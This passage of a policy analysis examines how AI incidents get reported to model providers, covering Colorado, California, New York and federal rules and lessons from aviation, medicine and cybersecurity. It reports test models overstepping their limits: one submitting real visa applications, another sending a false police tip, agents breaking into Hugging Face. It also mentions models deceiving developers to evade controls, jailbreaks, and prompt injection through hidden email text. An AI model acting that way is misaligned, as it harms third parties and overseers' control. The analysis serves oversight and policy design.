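Critics attacked the 2024 law mainly for its cost. When Polis signed it, he warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry groups told legislators that small businesses could not afford comprehensive risk-management programmes. Colorado was also increasingly alone, since other states had failed to pass similar laws. Some opponents also objected to the law's aims, calling it an expression of ideological priorities.

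A coalition of labour, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups defended the law. Its members stressed that people need protection when AI systems influence decisions about their lives and careers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, some companies may also have preferred the old approach. A risk-averse large company can plan around detailed rules, and complying with the 2024 law would have created a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A start-up may prefer to spend its money on growth and accept the risk of lawsuits.

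These arguments are about the law as a whole, not the 90-day reports specifically. The reports were probably a small part of the expense. A deployer would have had to write impact assessments every year whether or not anything went wrong, but would have had to report to the attorney general only after discovering discrimination. The legislature could have dropped the assessments and kept the reports. A better argument against the reports is that they required a company to hand the state evidence of its own unlawful conduct, which gave it a reason not to investigate. Adding a confidential report to the developer might have reduced that problem, but the new law does not require one.

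### x.AI's lawsuit and the attorney general's rules

Elon Musk's AI company x.AI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated several parts of the US Constitution (HR Dive (2026)). The federal government joined the case on x.AI's side. Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) put the pause into effect on 27 April. The order covers the 2024 law and any replacement from the 2026 legislative session, including the one Polis signed in May. Weiser may not open an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily ban enforcement.

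Lawyers have disagreed about when x.AI has to make that request. The order sets the deadline at 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" implementing the 2024 law or its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new law and got 11 June 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts from the end of the rulemaking, which fits the order's wording better.

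On that reading, the state will probably not be enforcing the new law when it takes effect. If Weiser adopts his final rules on 15 December 2026, x.AI has until 12 January 2027 to file its request. If the court rules on 1 March, Weiser can act only on violations after 15 March, and not at all if x.AI wins. The order does not change when companies' duties begin.

Weiser proposed rules on 11 August 2026. By early September he had received more than 60 comments, and on 6 October his department issued a revised draft, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The department held a public hearing on 26 October, and the main rules are due by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026)).

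So far, Colorado's rules do not require deployers to send reports back to developers. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) mentioned "disclosure and reporting requirements", but this may refer to the annual reporting required by a separate chatbot safety law that the notice also covers. For automated decisions, the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) describes documents that developers give to deployers and notices that deployers give to consumers.

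The August proposal did address longer supply chains. Mondaq's *Colorado Proposes Detailed Rules Implementing New ADMT And Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that a "midstream developer" would have to collect information from the developers above it and pass it on to those below. An integrator fits that description, so it would have to ask the model provider about known limitations. It might mention new ones when it asks, but the proposal would only require it to pass information downstream.

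The October draft would make employers explain rejections in more detail, including any score the tool produced and the data behind it. It would also presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's result and the decision matched it. More employers would then have to examine what their tools do, and some would presumably find faults, but they still would not have to report those faults to anyone.

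### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

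The term covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ordinary failures do not qualify, so a hospital assistant's wrong dose would normally fall outside the definition even if a child died.

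SB 53 does not require integrators or deployers to report, but they could presumably use the channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide for members of the public as well as developers. If a bank reported a suspected critical safety incident this way, the report would go to the state, and the bank would still have to decide whether to contact the model provider.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also puts the reporting duty on large developers of frontier models, who must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A company that only builds a product on such a model does not have to report.

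California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline both depend on what the developer knows, as under the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that hears little from its customers can therefore meet either deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. Illinois's SB 315 may differ, depending on who has to report under it and whether anyone else may use the reporting channel, so downstream companies there should check both points in its text.

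### The federal steps of October 2026

The federal government turned to incident reporting after models that Anthropic was testing acted on real systems. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed in October.

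The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force's demand is not a statute, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

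The day after that meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. These practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident.

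The practices also cover near misses and set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. They include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting a system. Much of this would be just as useful to a company investigating a customer's report. Colorado's 2024 law, by comparison, required a deployer to report only discrimination that had already happened.

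Neither step applies to deployers, at least in the form Hoefer describes. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent draft refunds but not send them, and the agent sends one anyway. That resembles a control incident, but the voluntary practices concern training and evaluation, not a bank's use of an agent in its business. The task force's demand applies to the model's developer, which may not know about the refund unless the bank tells it.

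Michael's process could matter more to downstream companies, because the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, many of which happen in their products. If a downstream company has zero data retention, it may be the only one with the transcript. A process that accepts reports only from laboratories would miss such a case unless the company had already sent the laboratory the transcript.

Developers can also be slow to notice what their own models do. During another Anthropic test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A duty to disclose incidents immediately would not have helped during the first two months, because Anthropic did not yet know about the tip.

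## Proposals for getting more reports to providers, and evidence from other industries

The AI laws of the EU, Colorado, California and New York do not require a hospital, bank or software company to report a model's faults to the model's provider. Lawmakers could impose such a duty, or providers could write it into their contracts. Other proposals would protect companies that report, set up a shared body to distribute reports, or replace written reports with automatic signals. Other industries have tried measures similar to each of these, with mixed results.

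### A legal duty to report upstream

A legal duty to report would help because the company that writes a report does the work, while every other company using the same model shares the benefit. If all of them had to report, none would gain an advantage by keeping quiet. Williams and colleagues say lawmakers could require companies that modify another company's model to monitor and record safety incidents and report them to the model's original developer.

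Their definition of a modification includes building software around a model, so the duty could cover the company that sells the bank its assistant. The definition leaves out companies that use a model as it is, so the bank would probably have no duty, although its staff are the first to hear a customer complain.

The main objection is that these companies are numerous, varied and often small. Williams and colleagues warn that some might leave the market because of the cost, or ignore the rules if they thought enforcement was unlikely. Many also lack the expertise to investigate a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes deployers as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt models to the settings where harm occurs.

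Lack of expertise is a better argument against requiring deployers to diagnose a failure than against requiring them to report it. A nurse can report that an AI assistant doubled a dose without knowing why. Lawmakers could also exempt companies below a certain number of employees, one of the criteria Williams and colleagues list, but a five-person firm can sell a faulty product to 100 hospitals.

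For now, Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance rather than a general duty. The guidance would tell companies to modify only models whose developers accept incident reports, and to report incidents promptly. If serious harm continued, the next step would be to regulate a small group of companies whose changes may have created unacceptable risks. Their two main obligations would be to register and to show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it. Reporting incidents to the model's developer is not one of them.

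*The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a smaller change to the EU's rules. Deployers of high-risk systems would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. The authority would learn of incidents sooner, but the provider of a high-risk system is usually the integrator, so the model provider would still depend on the integrator to pass on the report.

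### What hospitals must tell device manufacturers

Since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, US hospitals have had to report deaths linked to medical devices to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. The table combines the FDA's summary, *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, with the text of the hospital rule on the legal website FindLaw.

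| Who reports | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the hospital does not know who made the device | 10 working days |
| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
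| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

The hospital has to report the injury when information reasonably suggests that a device may have caused or contributed to it. It doesn't have to prove the cause, and it has to supply only what it can reasonably be expected to know. The statute also prevents private parties from using a hospital's report as evidence in a lawsuit unless the hospital knew the report was false.

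Under-reporting led Congress to create the duty. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were the least likely to be reported. That figure predates the duty, so it doesn't show how well the duty works. A later finding suggests that some device problems still go unreported because hospital staff don't record them. In 2012, the inspector general of the federal health department found that staff had not entered 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients into their hospitals' own reporting systems. This figure covers every kind of harm, not only harm from faulty devices.

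If companies recorded only 14% of AI failures, providers would not hear about the other 86%, even under a perfectly enforced duty to pass on every recorded failure. In the earlier example of 40 cases a month, the provider would receive 5.6 reports, compared with 1.2 when companies noticed 30% of cases and passed on a tenth of those.

The hospital rule also covers only deaths and serious injuries, so hospitals can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, cites an estimate that near misses in health care may be up to 300 times as common as harm. At that ratio, the 40 cases a month would cause about one injury every seven or eight months. A provider that received only injury reports would learn of the fault later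 than one that received 1.2 voluntary reports a month.

If the device rule were copied word for word, reports would not reach most model providers. A hospital can read the manufacturer's name on an infusion pump, but the name on a chat assistant is usually the integrator's, and the integrator would need a separate duty to pass the report on. AI failures may also be harder to investigate. A hospital can keep the pump for the manufacturer to examine, but a model that gave a wrong dose may give the right one next time, and the provider may have replaced that version before anyone investigates.

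The wording of a reporting duty can decide whether companies follow it. Wei and Heim describe US car manufacturers that exploited unclear rules on which safety documents they had to hand over. Some denied that a problem concerned safety, and one of them later recalled cars for that same problem. They also cite research on state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that removed this loophole. An AI law that covered only faults "caused by the model" would similarly let companies avoid reporting by blaming their own prompts.

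### The Cyber Resilience Act and software components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) comes closest to an upstream reporting duty for software. It covers products with digital elements, which Williams and colleagues say include AI systems. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report the vulnerability to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if the component is open-source. The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker, in a machine-readable format where appropriate.

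| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities |
| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers report vulnerabilities in components to the components' makers, and most other duties begin |

Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Article 13(6) sets no such deadline for telling the component's maker. A manufacturer that breaches either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The component duty has not yet started, so nobody knows how many reports it will produce.

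The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If hidden text in an email can make an AI assistant send private files to a stranger, that weakness probably qualifies, but the wrong dispute deadline does not. It is also unclear whether a model counts as a component when an integrator uses it through another company's API. A downloaded model inside the integrator's own product fits the definition of a component more easily.

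Ordinary software faults are also easier to hand over. Many recur whenever someone repeats the same steps, so the maker can confirm the fault, correct the code and run the steps again. Wei and Heim point out that developers can patch security flaws, while AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. If an engineer runs a conversation ten times without an error, the fault may be intermittent, the model may have changed, or there may be no fault. An integrator can't send the provider a corrected line of code for the weights, but a sensible equivalent would be to send the prompts that trigger the fault and the fraction of runs in which it appears.

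### Two proposals from autumn 2026

Recent proposals for better incident reporting concentrate on model developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), appeared on 18 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials had said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. EU rules covered it, but they do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons.

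The brief makes seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions
- specify which data frontier developers must preserve
- test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

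None of the seven recommendations mentions deployers, but better attribution could still help them. A bank that finds an unknown agent in its systems can't report it to the right company unless it can tell who runs the agent or made its model. Sharing lessons could help too, but the information would go from developers to everyone else.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should span the deployment supply chain, including downstream companies, because developers of open-weight models can't observe what happens to downloaded copies. They wrote the October memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab in response to New York's RAISE Act. As an example of the danger, they cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm, a program that spreads from device to device.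 The worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

The memo also recommends cheaper reporting infrastructure and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, since the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. These recommendations fit the problems of integrators and deployers better than GovAI's do. But the memo's main arguments don't settle whether a deployer should report to the state, the model provider or both. The provider of an open-weight model could warn other users and correct the next version, but could not change copies people had already downloaded.

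### A duty in the contract

A provider can change its contracts without waiting for a legislature, and the new terms can apply to customers in many countries. The provider can also ask for the details its engineers need, such as the model version and the number of failed runs, while a statute has to suit thousands of products.

However, a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A bank may have a contract with a software company but none with the model provider, and customers tend to report problems only to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. To address this, a model provider could require each integrator to put the same reporting duty into its own customers' contracts.

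Drug companies use such agreements. A company licensed to sell a medicine in the EU remains responsible for reporting suspected side effects when a partner markets the medicine for it, so its contract requires the partner to pass on any reports from doctors and patients. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a drug company chooses a limited number of partners and can audit them, while an AI provider may have thousands of customers who signed up with an email address and a credit card. The law also requires the drug company to report suspected side effects, but most AI model failures don't legally have to be reported to anyone.

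Enforcement is also awkward because the provider's strongest penalty is to cut off access, and fear of losing access is one reason integrators withhold reports. A reward might work better. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

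A provider could similarly offer API credits for reports. The company in the earlier example spent five hours on a report and could expect to save one hour. If an hour of its engineer's time costs €80, a credit of €320 would cover the difference. The provider would need to limit the credits to reports it could use, or it would soon receive many unusable ones.

### Protection for companies that report

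Fear of liability often keeps people in other fields from reporting incidents, and legal protection appears to make reporting more likely. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order disclosure of their reports, though this figure reflects their expectations rather than their actual reporting.

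The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where US pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA staff remove details that identify the reporter, and the FAA generally may not use the reports to punish anyone.

The FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reports her own inadvertent violation within ten days, if it did not involve a crime or an accident and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the new violation.

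The system had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, about 42,000 a year on average since 1975. Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that other sources had missed. They attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The same design did much worse on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough without the companies' support.

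Critics of such protection can argue that it lets careless companies avoid the consequences of their mistakes and deprives victims of evidence. A narrow rule would meet much of that objection. It could protect the report but not the logs, emails and complaints that already existed, and it could exclude deliberate misuse. A family could still use those records to prove that a hospital's AI assistant had given their child a double dose.

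The aviation model also fits AI poorly because no single organisation controls everything an integrator may fear: a lawsuit, action by a regulator and losing access to its model. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because the FAA would otherwise impose the punishment. IAPS proposes to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A similar law for integrators could protect them in court, but it would also have to restrict providers to stop them from suspending integrators' accounts.

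Even a credible promise might leave the customer with too much risk. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing a €5 million business meant an expected loss of €100,000. If the promise reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would still be €5,000, more than ten times the cost of the engineer's five hours. A provider could reduce the risk further by accepting reports through an intermediary that withheld the customer's name.

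### A shared body that distributes reports

An intermediary would be most useful for faults that affect several providers. For example, a jailbreak might work on three companies' models and lead to an average of 0.4 reports a month to each company. Any one provider would have about a 6% chance of receiving two or more reports in a month. An intermediary that received all the reports would have about a 34% chance, and it could warn all three companies after the first report.

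It could also combine accounts from people who see different parts of an event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Reports from air traffic staff make up 7% of the database and add detail to another 7%. Reports from a bank, a software company and a cloud platform could complement each other in a similar way.

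Some parts of such a body already exist. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to send one report to many recipients, but it does not store reports centrally or look for patterns in them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute describes the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety, and says details of its use are unclear. A report of a biased shortlist would not qualify. If a deployer had a report that did, it would probably have to persuade a member firm to pass it on.

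Sharing can fail because the participants compete. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to disclose information about their models and training data, and that companies may worry about competition law when they exchange safety information. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers.

Anonymity is also difficult because an integrator's system prompt may both identify the company and trigger the fault. NASA's staff handle a similar problem by contacting a pilot for more information before they remove her name. An AI body could keep the integrator's contact details until an engineer had reproduced the fault, then send the other providers a shorter test without the original prompt. That would be harder than removing a pilot's name, because staff would have to run the test on several models to check that the fault still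 appeared.

Another body could also add to the paperwork. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates, according to figures that Wei and Heim cite. The Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better precedent. It is a single point of contact for reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other events, and it sends each report to the responsible agency. The same arrangement would help a deployer that didn't know who made its model.

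### Automatic signals

Software could send a provider some information without anyone writing a report. When a bank employee corrects an assistant's answer, for example, the bank's system could send the model version, the time and a code for "wrong fact", but none of the conversation. This would avoid most of the work of reporting and much of the confidentiality problem. If corrections doubled on the day of a model update, the provider would have a reason to investigate.

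Cloud services already rely heavily on automatic monitoring, but it works less well for AI services than for others. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms than people did (11.0% compared with 6.6%).

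Part of the gap may be because the services were new. Nearly 46% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so the figures may have improved since. But a wrong dispute deadline would still be hard for any monitor to catch. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that some incidents with diffuse effects may come to light only if the people affected report them.

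Rare faults also don't show up in simple counts. If staff correct 1% of the 4 million monthly conversations in the earlier example, the provider receives 40,000 signals. That total varies by about 200 in either direction by chance, so a fault that added 40 corrections would go unnoticed. A fault in one conversation in 1,000 would add 4,000 corrections and stand out. Automatic signals therefore suit common failures and sudden changes, but someone still has to describe a rare fault.

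### When more reports make the problem worse

Each of these proposals could send providers more reports than their staff can read. Wei and Heim warn that a low reporting threshold can flood a system with reports of doubtful value, and that product complaints can crowd out safety problems. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem with automatic monitoring, where people have to check many alerts.

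The cost depends on how long each report takes to assess and how many prove useful:

hours per useful report = hours to assess one report ÷ share that are useful

Microsoft's service for OpenAI models had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023, according to figures that Williams and colleagues cite. If each of 18,000 customers sent one report a month and each report took half an hour to assess, assessment would take 9,000 hours a month, or about 60 full-time employees. Finding each useful report would take an hour of assessment if half of the reports were useful, and ten hours if only 5% were.

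Realistically, as few as 5% of the reports sent to an open channel may be valid. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about 5% of that year's security reports to the project had described real vulnerabilities and about 20% were worthless AI-generated text. The project ended its bug bounty in early 2026. Its reporters had hoped for payment, but an integrator with a real fault in its product may not need payment to report it, so a channel for business customers could receive a higher share of valid reports.

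Reports of harmless events can still be useful. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If the hospital had discarded the harmless cases, it would have lost most of its information about what could go wrong. Duplicate reports can also be useful because they show how often a fault occurs and under what conditions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the field has not settled whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many.

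Other industries limit the burden by filtering reports in stages. Wei and Heim describe systems for pesticides and nuclear power in which local or national bodies handle most cases and pass on those with wider lessons. For AI, the integrator is the natural first filter, because it can check whether an outdated document or a broken tool caused the fault before anyone contacts the model provider. But it is also the company most likely to close the case once its own product works. A rule could let integrators report routine faults as a monthly count, with one worked example of each type, and require separate reports only for serious harm or faults they cannot explain.
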